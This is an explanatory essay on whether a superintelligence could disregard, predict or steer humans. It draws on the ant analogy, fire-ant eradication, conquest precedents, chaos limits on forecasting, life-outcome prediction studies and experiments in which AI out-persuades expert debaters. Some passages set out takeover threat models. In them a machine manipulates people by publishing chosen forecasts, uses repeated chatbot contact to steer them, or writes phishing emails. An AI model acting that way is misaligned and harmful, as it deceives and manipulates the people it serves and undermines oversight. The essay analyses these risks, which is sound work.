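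In his letter, Alexander had already replied to this kind of question with an argument from *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a 2017 joke paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues. The paper gives a mock proof that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because size is not a single quantity. One person is tall and thin and another is short and fat. A snake can be several metres long but only a few centimetres high, and a bubble has a large surface with almost nothing inside. By this argument, it would be naive to call any machine "bigger than a human", yet a cruise ship is obviously bigger than a person.

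The joke works because the ship is larger by every measure that matters. Something that is ahead on every dimension is ahead overall, however the dimensions are weighted. A superintelligence would be more intelligent than people in the same sense, so the comparison wouldn't require a single scale. Kelly's argument is stronger against comparisons between minds with different strengths, such as a squirrel and a calculator, but it cannot show that all future machines will be uneven in this way.

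Being able to rank intelligence also doesn't provide a unit for measuring it. The essayist Mike Brock makes this objection in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, where he quotes Sam Altman's claim that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it. Altman wrote of "linearly increasing intelligence", which makes sense only if equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of intelligence. The Mohs hardness scale ranks minerals by which can scratch which, with diamond at 10, corundum at 9 and topaz at 8. The ranking is reliable, but the steps are unequal. Diamond is several times as hard as corundum, and the difference between corundum and topaz is much smaller. Similarly, people can say that one AI is more intelligent than another without being able to say that it is twice as intelligent or that intelligence is growing exponentially.

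### Does more intelligence keep buying more power?

Even with an agreed ranking of intelligence, we would not know how much a more intelligent machine could achieve. Yudkowsky gave an optimistic estimate of what thought can do in his story *That Alien Message* (2008), in which people discover that they live inside a simulation run by aliens who think much more slowly than they do. The aliens send them a few pictures, years apart. Human scientists use the time between pictures to work out the physics of the aliens' world, and they take control of it before the aliens realise what is happening.

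Yudkowsky argued that people use evidence very inefficiently. In principle, each binary digit of data can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so ten digits can pick out one hypothesis among 1,024. A single photograph contains millions of digits. He claimed an ideal reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple".

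He said only that it would consider the theory, not prefer it to Newton's. The distinction matters because the two theories differ by roughly one part in a billion at the Earth's surface. Over a fall of one metre, that is about a nanometre, which is far too little for a webcam to record, and no amount of intelligence can extract information that a recording does not contain. Most of the digits in a picture describe things such as the lighting and the colour of the apple, which don't help to determine which theory of gravity is right.

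The history of physics offers some support to both sides. Mateus Araújo, a reader of Aaronson's blog, argued that the theories Einstein needed for special relativity existed by 1862. A faster or better thinker could have found special relativity 43 years earlier, without waiting for a new experiment. Einstein also reached general relativity with very little new data. But physicists needed measurements of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing the Sun to know that he was right.

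Kelly called the belief that thinking alone can solve most problems "thinkism". Pinker told Aaronson that speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold, since somebody still has to build the particle accelerators and run the clinical trials. A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law makes this more precise. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

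1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If thinking takes half of a project's time, a thousandfold speed-up of thought makes the project only about twice as fast. If thinking takes 90% of the time, the project becomes about ten times as fast, and at 99% it becomes about 91 times as fast. The benefit therefore depends mostly on how much of the work faster thinking cannot speed up. It could be enormous in pure mathematics and small in a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

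The formula assumes that the experiments stay the same. A better scientist would choose more informative ones, run many at once and replace some with calculation. AlphaFold2 can predict the shape of many proteins in minutes, while laboratory work on a single one can take months. But it could save that work only after learning from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had already measured.

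Chollet argued that the returns to intelligence diminish even among humans. He accepted that someone with an IQ of 130 is likelier to do well in life than someone with an IQ of 70, but saw no evidence that an IQ of 170 brings more achievement than one of 130. However, *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson et al., 2010) reviewed studies of people who had scored in the top 1% on mathematics tests at about the age of thirteen, and those near the top of that group later earned more doctorates and patents than those near the bottom. Both comparisons concern small differences between human brains, and we can't infer from either what a mind far outside the human range would achieve.

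The benefit of extra intelligence also varies by task. In noughts and crosses it soon stops helping, but chess engines kept improving long after they beat the best humans. In AI research, each further gain has cost more money than the last, according to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, although AI systems may now be doing enough of the work to offset this.

Diminishing returns would also offer less protection in a contest than in science. Suppose one investment firm forecasts prices correctly 51% of the time, and a rival spends ten times as much to be right 52% of the time. If both are competing for the same trades, the better forecaster may still take most of the profit.

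## Is the comparison with ants sound?

Nobody can say how much power a given gain in intelligence would bring, so writers often use the familiar gap between people and ants as a comparison. They use it to support three different claims: that a superintelligence would destroy people because they were in its way, without hating them; that it could predict what people will do; and that it could make them do what it wants. One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a driver can flatten an anthill without predicting or controlling what the ants do.

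### What the comparison is meant to show

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known version of the comparison in 2015, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. A teacher of AI had asked whether it was naive to dismiss the popular fear of "evil AI". *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces his reply that the real risk is competence rather than malice. "You're probably not an evil ant-hater who steps on ants out of malice", he wrote, but if you run a hydroelectric project and there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". Hawking used the passage again in his last book, which is quoted in *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (World Economic Forum, 2018).

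This claim is only about disregard, since the engineer needs to know nothing about the ants. In the same session, Hawking did say that machines could exceed our intelligence by more than ours exceeds that of snails. But he attributed the danger to resources, because a very intelligent AI would probably try to get more of them whatever its goal, and people might be using them.

The writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris made the same claim in a 2016 TED talk. He said people sometimes step over ants to spare them, but when ants are in the way of a new building, "we annihilate them without a qualm" (Digitalcast transcript). He feared machines that would treat people with "similar disregard" (Davey, 2016). Stock (2026), in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, finds it plausible that within 200 years people will seem like ants to superintelligences and "be disposed of easily, even inadvertently",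 although he doesn't expect AI to doom humanity.

Other writers use animals to illustrate how little people might understand of a superintelligence. The blog Wait But Why (2015) pictured intelligence as a staircase, with a machine near the top that would be "to us as we are to ants". In the same passage, quoted in Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016), the machine "could try for years to teach us the simplest inkling of what it knows". In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says that squirrels know nothing of guns or traps, so they could not explain how people would kill them all.

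Both examples concern what the weaker side fails to understand about the stronger, so neither supports the claim that the stronger side can predict the weaker. A squirrel doesn't understand guns, but that doesn't help the hunter predict which branch it will jump to next.

Writers who say that people control other species tend to speak of animals in general rather than ants. The sceptical essayist at GBH described a fear that machines will control us the way we "have been able to dominate planet earth and her many species". But people dominate the planet and rats still live under their cities, so dominating a species is not the same as controlling it. Hawking and Harris never said that people can predict or steer ants, and the evidence from real ants suggests that such a claim would be hard to support.

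### Predicting a colony and predicting an ant

Deborah Gordon, a Stanford biologist, has studied a population of red harvester ants near Rodeo, New Mexico, since 1985. These ants eat seeds that wind and floods scatter over the desert. Many other ants lay scent trails to food, but harvester ant foragers spread out and search, as *Regulation of harvester ant foraging as a closed-loop excitable system* explains. No ant gives orders, and none knows how much food there is. A forager leaves in a stream of others, walks quickly for up to 20 metres, searches alone until it finds a seed, and goes straight home. *Interactions with Combined Chemical Cues Inform Harvester Ant Foragers' Decisions* reports that how long the trip takes depends mainly on the search.

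When seeds are plentiful, foragers return sooner, so ants waiting inside the nest entrance meet more of them. Each meeting makes a waiting ant more likely to leave. This gives the colony a simple way to match its foraging to the food supply.

Gordon and her colleagues tested this by keeping foragers from re-entering the nest for a few minutes and counting how many ants went out before, during and after. *Harvester Ant Colony Variation in Foraging Activity and Response to Humidity* reports 94 of these trials, run with 17 colonies between 2009 and 2011. Returning foragers had a stronger effect on departures when the air was humid, and some colonies were consistently more active than others from year to year. Someone who knows the weather and a colony's history can therefore predict fairly well how active that colony will be.

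*The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information* describes a mathematical model of the process. Its simulated colonies sent out ants at rates reasonably close to those of real colonies, though both involved a lot of randomness. At busy times, returning ants overtake one another like cars on a motorway, and their arrivals closely follow a Poisson process, in which a count that averages N typically varies by about √N.

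Suppose an average of 25 ants return each minute. The count for any particular minute will typically differ from that average by about 5, or 20%. If the average holds steady for an hour, the expected total is 1,500 and the typical error is about 39, or less than 3%. The forecast for the hour is good, but it doesn't show which ant will come back next or where it found its seed.

To predict the path of an ant searching for seeds, a biologist would need to know where the seeds lie and how the ant will respond to every pebble. The difficulty is mostly a lack of information, and a far cleverer biologist with the same information would have the same trouble. The walk home is easier to predict, because an ant with a seed heads for the nest.

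### Controlling ants with their own signals

People can make ants do some things on demand. Gordon's team dropped imitation foragers into nest entrances. Those that smelled of both foragers and seeds brought more ants out to forage, but either smell alone had no effect.

In the 1950s, the Harvard biologist Edward O. Wilson had found a cruder trick. Dead ants give off oleic acid, and when he dabbed some on live ants, their nestmates carried them to the refuse pile. But Gordon reported in 1983 that even this signal, which biologists can copy exactly, doesn't have a fixed effect. The response depends on what the colony is doing. When many ants were cleaning the nest, they took scraps of paper treated with oleic acid to the refuse pile. When many were foraging, they took the same scraps into the nest, as they would food.

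Farmers have used ants against crop pests since about AD 400 (Grace 2023), without such chemistry. In southern China, citrus growers hung nests of weaver ants in their trees and laid bamboo strips between the branches as bridges. The growers put the ants where their ordinary hunting was useful, rather than directing them.

### The campaign against the fire ant

The red imported fire ant reached the port of Mobile, Alabama, from South America in the 1930s. It has a painful sting, and it spread quickly through the southern United States. In 1957 Congress voted $2.4 million to begin eradicating it. Aircraft scattered granules of heptachlor and dieldrin, two long-lasting insecticides, which killed birds, fish and farm animals as well as ants. Rachel Carson made the campaign one of her main examples of reckless spraying in *Silent Spring* (1962).

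The Department of Agriculture then switched to Mirex, a slow poison that it mixed with soybean oil and soaked into grains of corncob. Foragers took the grains home as food and shared the oil with their nestmates, and the poison eventually reached the queen deep underground. For about fifteen years, aircraft spread the bait over a total of more than 100 million acres, counting repeat treatments, and it killed most of the colonies it reached.

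The fire ants came back because Mirex also killed the native ants that competed with them, and young fire-ant queens, which fly before they settle, soon reoccupied the empty ground. Scientists then found Mirex in human tissue, and the Environmental Protection Agency ended its use in 1978. By then, the federal and state governments had spent roughly $200 million, and the ants held several times as much land as they had in 1957. Wilson called the campaign "the Vietnam of entomology". Fire ants now occupy more than 300 million acres.

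The fire ant survived because it breeds fast and flies, not because it outwitted anyone. It also survived because Americans wanted to get rid of it without losing their cattle or poisoning themselves. A government indifferent to everything else that lived in Alabama could probably have cleared the state of them. The failure to eradicate the ants is therefore only partly reassuring, since the machine that Hawking feared would be just as indifferent.

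Smaller campaigns have succeeded. New Zealand found fire ants near Napier in 2006, restricted the movement of soil and plants out of the area, laid bait, and declared the ants eradicated three years later. On the uninhabited Galápagos island of Marchena, a team used bait to remove little fire ants from around 20 hectares. In both places, people found the ants while they still occupied a small area, and then kept searching for survivors. Australia has cleared several small outbreaks of fire ants in the same way, but has been fighting the main one, around Brisbane, since 2001. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, made a poisoned gel for Argentine ants more effective by adding a synthetic trail scent.

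So although people are vastly more intelligent than ants, they cannot fully predict or control colonies. They can make useful forecasts and exert some influence, but their attempts to remove colonies have had mixed results. Still, anyone with a shovel can destroy any nest they find, and builders bury nests every day without noticing. The evidence from real ants strongly supports only one of the three claims, the one about disregard.

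A machine that disregarded people as people disregard ants could do much more harm to humanity than people have done to ants. One estimate from 2022 put the world's ants at about 20 quadrillion, or some 2.5 million for every person. They are tiny, breed quickly and live in many places that nobody wants to build on, so human indifference has left most of them alone. People are few by comparison, take years to grow up and need large areas of farmland.

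### Where people differ from ants

The most obvious difference is language. People sometimes say that an AI would no more trade with us than we trade with ants, and Katja Grace, whose objections to the basic argument for AI risk came up earlier, asked why we don't. Ants could do plenty of valuable work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or checking walls for leaks. She worked out a price for sweeping a small cafeteria:

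- An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat 2 kilograms, which costs about $3 if they accept sugar. Perhaps $5 would tempt them away from foraging for themselves.
- A colony of meat ants might strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass in three weeks, or about 70 grams a day.
- The crumbs on the cafeteria floor weigh perhaps 50 grams, and a human cleaner charges around $35 an hour.

The figures are guesses, and stripping a carcass is a different task from sweeping a floor, but they illustrate Grace's point. People don't trade with ants because we can't tell the ants what we want or what we would offer in return. Even a deal as simple as "leave the house and we'll put honey in the garden" would benefit both sides. An AI could talk to people, so it wouldn't face this obstacle. Grace doubts that the AI's more advanced concepts would get in the way, since a simple bargain needs only simple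 ones.

However, being able to talk doesn't guarantee that anyone will want to trade. Grace accepts that AI will probably eventually do everything people can do. Horses understood commands and did valuable work for centuries, and the United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920. Tractors and lorries then did the work more cheaply, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. People could be in a stronger position than horses because they own property and can refuse to give it up, but only while AI respects or fears their refusal.

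*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* offers a more hopeful comparison, in which clever bees worry that humans will exterminate them. The bees would be right that human activity puts them at some risk, but they would overrate the danger if they forgot that humans need pollination. This protection has limits. Beekeepers look after honeybees with great care, while several wild bumblebee species that farmers rely on less have become rare.

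Another difference is that people would have made the AI, whereas ants had no part in making us. *Help me to understand AI alignment* treats this as the most important difference. If ants had designed human brains so that we found ants as lovable as puppies and hurting them as painful as touching a hot stove, they would have little to fear from us. Conitzer, who built his chapter on the ant comparison, agrees that the comparison is "very much broken" on this point, because people and ants both evolved.

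The advantage is real, but engineers do not design an AI's values the way this imagined ant designs a brain. They train a system on examples and rewards and watch how it behaves. The ants would have to raise human beings by rewarding kind acts, without being able to tell whether the kindness was sincere. The machine would also have a great deal of information about its makers. Biologists had to work out the habits of ants by blocking nest entrances and counting, but language models learn from a vast amount of human letters, manuals, confessions and arguments. The comparison with ants therefore understates people's disadvantage in prediction and control.

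Unlike ants, people can find out that someone is trying to predict or manipulate them. No fire ant learned what the corncob was for or warned another colony about it. Someone who discovers a fraud can tell a newspaper, and someone who hears a forecast of their behaviour can do the opposite out of spite. But this defence works only if people know about the attempt, and a machine could keep its forecasts secret. Even knowing is not always enough, since people still fall for well-known tricks.

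Institutions help people act on such warnings. A government can inspect a data centre, order a company to shut a system down, or share what it has learned with other governments. Ants have nothing comparable. But an outsider can also take over a chain of command. Nobody can take over a harvester-ant colony this way, because it has no leader, and even the queen only lays eggs. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa. Atahualpa kept giving orders from captivity, and his subjects brought Pizarro a fortune in gold and silver.

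### Chimpanzees and conquerors

The gap between people and chimpanzees is much smaller than the gap between people and ants. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human one, and an adult chimpanzee would probably beat an unarmed person in a fight. People still decide whether chimpanzees survive. There may have been a million chimpanzees in 1900, and recent estimates are mostly below 300,000. Hunters killed many, but others died because people cleared forests for timber and farms, which fits Hawking's version. It also suggests that disregard can be deadly even when the gap is much smaller.

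People control chimpanzees more with cages and guns than with foresight, and chimpanzees have suddenly attacked keepers who had known them for years. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) describes being accidentally bitten on the finger by his pet rabbit and reflecting that a tiger would have killed him. He worries that people are about to live with something that outclasses them in intelligence as a tiger does in strength. But a tiger is dangerous to its owner even though it is less intelligent, so intelligence alone doesn't determine who is safe.

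Our ancestors took a very long time to gain this power over other apes, and they did it in groups that passed on tools and knowledge. A human genius alone in a forest would not have threatened chimpanzees. The comparison is therefore a better fit for a large population of AI systems that share what they learn than for a single brilliant machine.

One human society can conquer another without being more intelligent. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, argued in a 2020 essay that the conquests of Pizarro, Hernán Cortés and the Portuguese admiral Afonso de Albuquerque are precedents for an AI takeover. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. His men were no cleverer than the Aztecs, but they had steel, horses and ships, and smallpox killed a large part of the city's population during the war.

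Language mattered as much as weapons. Cortés relied on interpreters, above all an enslaved woman now known as Malinche, to learn which peoples resented Aztec rule. He persuaded the Tlaxcalans and others to join him, and they supplied most of the army that took the city. Grace is right that people can bargain with a stronger power, as the Tlaxcalans did, but within a few generations the Spanish crown had eroded many of the privileges they had won.

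The conquests are a selective sample, though. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men and much the same advantages in weapons. He found no rich empire to capture and no powerful allies. Hunger and disease wore his men down, and only four survived. Cortés lost hundreds of soldiers in one night when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital in 1520, and he recovered only because the Tlaxcalans took him in.

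## How far can people be predicted and steered?

Researchers can test directly how predictable people are. Forecasts of human behaviour often fail. Some fail because forecasters lack data or good methods, which a superintelligence might overcome, but others fail because of limits in the world that would apply to any mind.

### Chaos and the prediction window

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in how it starts grow exponentially. It can follow exact laws, with no randomness at all, and still defeat long-range forecasts, because nobody can measure its starting state perfectly. An initial error of δ grows to about δe^(λt) after a time t, where λ is the rate at which errors grow in that system. The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some larger size, Δ. Setting δe^(λt) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the length of the prediction window:

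t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because the length of a forecast grows with the logarithm of precision, even a huge improvement in measurement extends it only modestly. Measuring a million times more precisely adds ln(1,000,000)/λ, or about 14/λ. If errors double every day, 1/λ is about 1.4 days, so the forecast extends about 20 days further. Another millionfold improvement adds only another 20 days. The gain is even smaller for real weather, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow faster than errors in large storms.

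Averages are often easier to predict than particular events, as they were with the ants. Anyone can say that July in Paris will probably be warmer than January.

AI Impacts argued that chaos would prevent a superintelligence from being omniscient, and applied the argument to the brain. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. Nobody knows whether a whole brain can magnify an atom-sized difference into a different decision. If it can, even a superintelligence would sometimes be unable to predict how a person will respond, and precise, long-term manipulation would be harder.

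Some readers replied that omniscience is the wrong standard. Trillions of unusually able human minds working together at a hundred times normal speed would not be omniscient, yet they could far outdo humanity. Others pointed out that people manipulate one another every day without superintelligence. A swindler who phones pretending to be from the victim's bank cannot predict the victim's exact words, but knows roughly how frightened customers behave.

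Chaos therefore makes it very unlikely that a machine could know years ahead what each person will do. Researchers can't tell from chaos alone how much a machine could predict over shorter periods or in less detail, so they have to find out by trying.

### Predicting lives, posts and births

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the largest attempts to predict how people's lives turn out. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used data from a study that had followed American children born around 2000. They tried to predict six outcomes when the children were 15, including their school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also saw the outcomes for half of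 the families and had to predict the rest.

The organisers scored each team by comparing its errors with those of someone who guesses the average for every family:

R² = 1 − (team's squared error) / (squared error of guessing the average)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average, since √0.8 is about 0.89. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the winners. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

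Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why (*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, 2023). They divided the errors into irreducible error, which is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data, and learning error, which comes from misjudging the average outcome for such people.

A boy given the pseudonym Charles illustrates irreducible error. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but he reported 1.75. He attended an online school and had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games during lessons. His mother later ordered him back upstairs, and his grades recovered. Nothing recorded when he was nine could have been used to foresee this. A girl given the pseudonym Hennessey had said that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four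 possible answers, but the survey had no answer for their physical fights or her mother's calls to the police.

More questions might have captured Hennessey's situation, but they can also increase learning error. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be 2^12,942 combinations, far more than there are atoms in the universe. With so many combinations, almost every child in the data is unique, and a model has few similar children to learn from.

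"Irreducible" here means irreducible with the data the teams had. A machine with access to Charles's computer would have detected the games on the first day, but it couldn't have predicted them six years earlier.

Researchers have also tried to calculate how well a perfect forecaster could do. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues studied 852 million Twitter posts and tried to predict how often other users would repost each one, using only information available beforehand. Their best model reached an R² of 0.48 on the posts they had the most information about. How often a user's earlier posts had been reposted was almost as useful as everything else combined, and the content of the new post helped very little.

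Martin and colleagues then simulated 8 billion posts spreading through an artificial network of 7 million users. They knew exactly how catchy each post was and who had sent it, so only luck remained unknown. When every post was equally catchy, their predictions had an R² of 0.93. When catchiness varied by just 15% from post to post, the best possible R² fell to 0.60, probably because the catchiest posts spread furthest and most erratically. An R² of 0.60 is not far above what the real model achieved, although a real network is more complicated.

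The upper limit on predictive accuracy is higher for births. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026), Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues ran a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The researchers first used a survey of 1,382 people, and some later used government records on about 6 million. The organisers scored the predictions with F1, which reaches 1 only if a model identifies everyone who had a child and no one who didn't.

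The best survey model scored 0.76. When it predicted a birth, it was right 91% of the time, but it missed a third of the people who had a child. The best model based on government records scored 0.59. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high score easier to get, but the survey model also had smaller errors when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people. A very simple model that used only people's survey answers about whether and when they intended to have children scored 0.64. The government records contained nothing comparable to those answers.

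To estimate the highest possible score, Sivak and colleagues simulated births that depended only on three facts about each person (age, partnership and intentions) and on luck in conceiving, pregnancy loss and failed contraception. A forecaster who knew the three facts could score between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. This luck therefore explains only part of the gap between 0.76 and 1. The rest comes from missing information, imperfect methods, and kinds of luck that the simulation left out, such as meeting a new partner.

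More of the same data would help little, since the model based on government records barely improved when given data on more than about 100,000 people. A language model trained on written life histories did no better than older methods. A superintelligence would gain more from new kinds of information, especially what people intend and what has happened to them recently.

### When people learn of the forecast

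People, unlike clouds, can hear a prediction about themselves and change their plans. Suppose the share of drivers who take a motorway is 0.8 − 0.6p, where p is the share the radio predicts. If the radio predicts 80%, many drivers avoid the expected traffic jam and only 32% take the motorway. But a forecast of 50% comes true, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can be correct in this way if people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast.

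Imagine a stubborn person who always orders coffee when told they will order tea, and tea when told they will order coffee. No prediction of the order can be right if it is announced to this person. But anyone who knows about the habit can get them to order tea by predicting coffee.

Deciding by coin toss is a better defence than spite, as long as the predictor cannot see or influence the toss. But few people want to choose a job or a spouse this way.

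A forecast can also cause what it predicts. If customers believe their bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank may fail as a result. If people trusted a machine's forecasts, the machine could steer them by choosing which forecasts to publish.

### Why steering needs less foresight

Steering can succeed where long-range prediction fails, because a controller can watch what happens and correct it. If it checks a chaotic system every τ units of time, measures it with an error of δ and corrects what it finds, the error stays below roughly

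δe^(λτ)

however long the process lasts. If errors double every day, a daily correction never lets the error grow to more than twice its starting size. Without correction, it would be about a thousand times its starting size after ten days.

Film studios do this when they change their advertising after seeing a film's opening-weekend takings. Martin and colleagues left forecasts based on early results out of their study because a post's success is much easier to predict once it has begun to spread, but a marketing department that wants a hit has no reason to exclude them.

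Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to steer something, since a small push can have a large effect. In the early 1980s NASA used very little fuel to send a satellite from a point between the Earth and the Sun, past the Moon several times, and on to a comet. This was possible because a slight change of speed near that point leads to a completely different path. But NASA had to know the satellite's position very accurately and keep correcting its course.

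To steer people, a controller likewise has to see what they are doing, have some way to influence them, and act before its errors grow too large. In a reply to AI Impacts, one reader suggested that if a machine needed continual contact to keep its influence over someone, a stay in the countryside might undo it. Other people also have influence, and a parent who sees a teenager every evening may be able to undo the influence of a much cleverer stranger who writes once a month.

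### AI models of individual people

Psychologists have begun to use language models to predict what individuals will choose. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues introduced one called Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They trained one of Meta's language models on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In tests on people whose choices were not in the training data, Centaur assigned an average probability (geometric mean) of about 64% to the choice each person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models that psychologists had built for each kind of experiment.

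Critics doubt that Centaur works like a human mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test where people usually recall about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some experiments with an instruction to always give the same answer. In some tasks, Centaur still predicted what people had chosen under the original instructions, which suggests that it relied more on patterns in the answers than on the task.

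A model can predict people without thinking like them, but if it relies on patterns from familiar experiments, it may fail in new situations, which someone trying to control people would constantly meet. Centaur predicts the next choice in a laboratory task with a few fixed options, which is much easier than predicting whom someone will marry.

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues used a language model to imitate 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer spoke to each person for about two hours, and the model used the transcript to answer survey questions as that person. Its answers matched the person's about 69% of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only about 81% of the time, so the simulations were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. Simulations given only facts such as age, sex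 and race were 71% as accurate.

A high percentage can be misleading, because many people give similar answers and a model can do well by guessing the usual one. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues therefore tested whether such simulations capture how people differ. They used people's answers to about 500 questions to simulate them in 19 new studies. The average correlation between simulated and real answers was only about 0.2, so the simulations accounted for roughly 4% of the differences between people. These systems predict how people answer in general much better than how any one person will answer.

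### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence on steering comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In the first three experiments, people rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

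The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. That was 8.2 points more than ordinary people achieved, 5.9 more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 more than elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing, and they could win up to £1,000. In a later round, 43 of them trained for another eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

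The advantage disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as the debaters. Normally it answered in under a second with about 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. Across the groups, persuasiveness was closely related to the number of claims, more so than to the number of accurate claims. Participants were bad at telling true claims from false ones.

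A machine can therefore beat the best human persuaders without knowing anything remarkable about its audience, by supplying more arguments than a person can type in the same time. This is a real advantage, but it is very different from being able to find the one sentence that will make a particular person obey.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour as well as opinion. People received £1 and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, while those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity gave 7 pence more.

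Most of the persuasive effect faded within months. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants in the policy experiments again after five to ten months. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When people in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

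### Testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had predicted a different result in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute arguing that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. They expect that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that chance limits how well either task can be done, and that people are already close to that limit. Each also helped write a study that gives evidence for such limits. Narayanan worked on the Fragile Families paper and Kapoor on the study of Dutch births.

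A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, says these predictions are already false or soon will be. Its claim about persuasion is too strong. Agreeing with a policy requires no sacrifice, and many people give to charity because they want to. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same objection to an earlier test in which an AI persuaded people to give up a £20 bonus.

Fraud is closer to what they meant. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent personalised phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link, to 101 volunteers. An AI system that researched its targets and wrote the emails on its own got 54% of them to click, matching human experts and far exceeding the 12% for ordinary spam. The AI was an older model, and clicking a link is a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

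But the persuasion experiments undermine the reasoning behind the prediction. If human persuaders were already near the limit, no AI could have beaten champion debaters so consistently. Narayanan and Kapoor also held that human slowness is irrelevant to most tasks, but in these conversations it decided the outcome. They had admitted not knowing how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. A reader who allows a lot can say that the debaters lost only because they type slowly, but real campaigns will not slow their AI down to match human typing.

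Forecasting is closer to a direct test. In ForecastBench, a continuing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people and AI models estimate the probabilities of future events. The contest uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with exceptional records, had an adjusted score of 0.081, and the best language model had 0.101. A well-calibrated forecaster would score about 0.08 if always 91% sure and about 0.10 if always 89% sure. The institute extended the trend and expected the models to match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028.

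Other AI systems have competed with people on the forecasting site Metaculus. One built by the British company Mantic finished eighth among more than 500 entrants in a summer 2025 tournament. It came fourth in the next one, which ended around the start of 2026.

These results neither confirm nor refute the prediction about forecasting. AI had overtaken most human entrants by early 2026 and was improving quickly. But matching the best people would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who also allow the humans to work in teams and use simple tools. If the models match the best people and then stop improving, that would support the idea that people were already near the limit, whereas if they keep improving at the same rate, the limit must be further away.

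### From one conversation to a population

A shift of 13 points on a scale of agreement is far from control. Of the people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, so about half still did not. The participants had also all volunteered for paid research and given the AI their attention for a quarter of an hour. A company could run enough copies of an AI to talk to 50 million voters for 14 minutes each, nearly 12 million hours in total, but as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, it would have trouble getting most people to take part.

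Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so a system that tried to steer people through conversation could reach a large audience. Regular contact would also allow the correction that steering needs, because the system could measure what had worked and try again before the effect faded. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, or whether people grow tired of them and stop listening.

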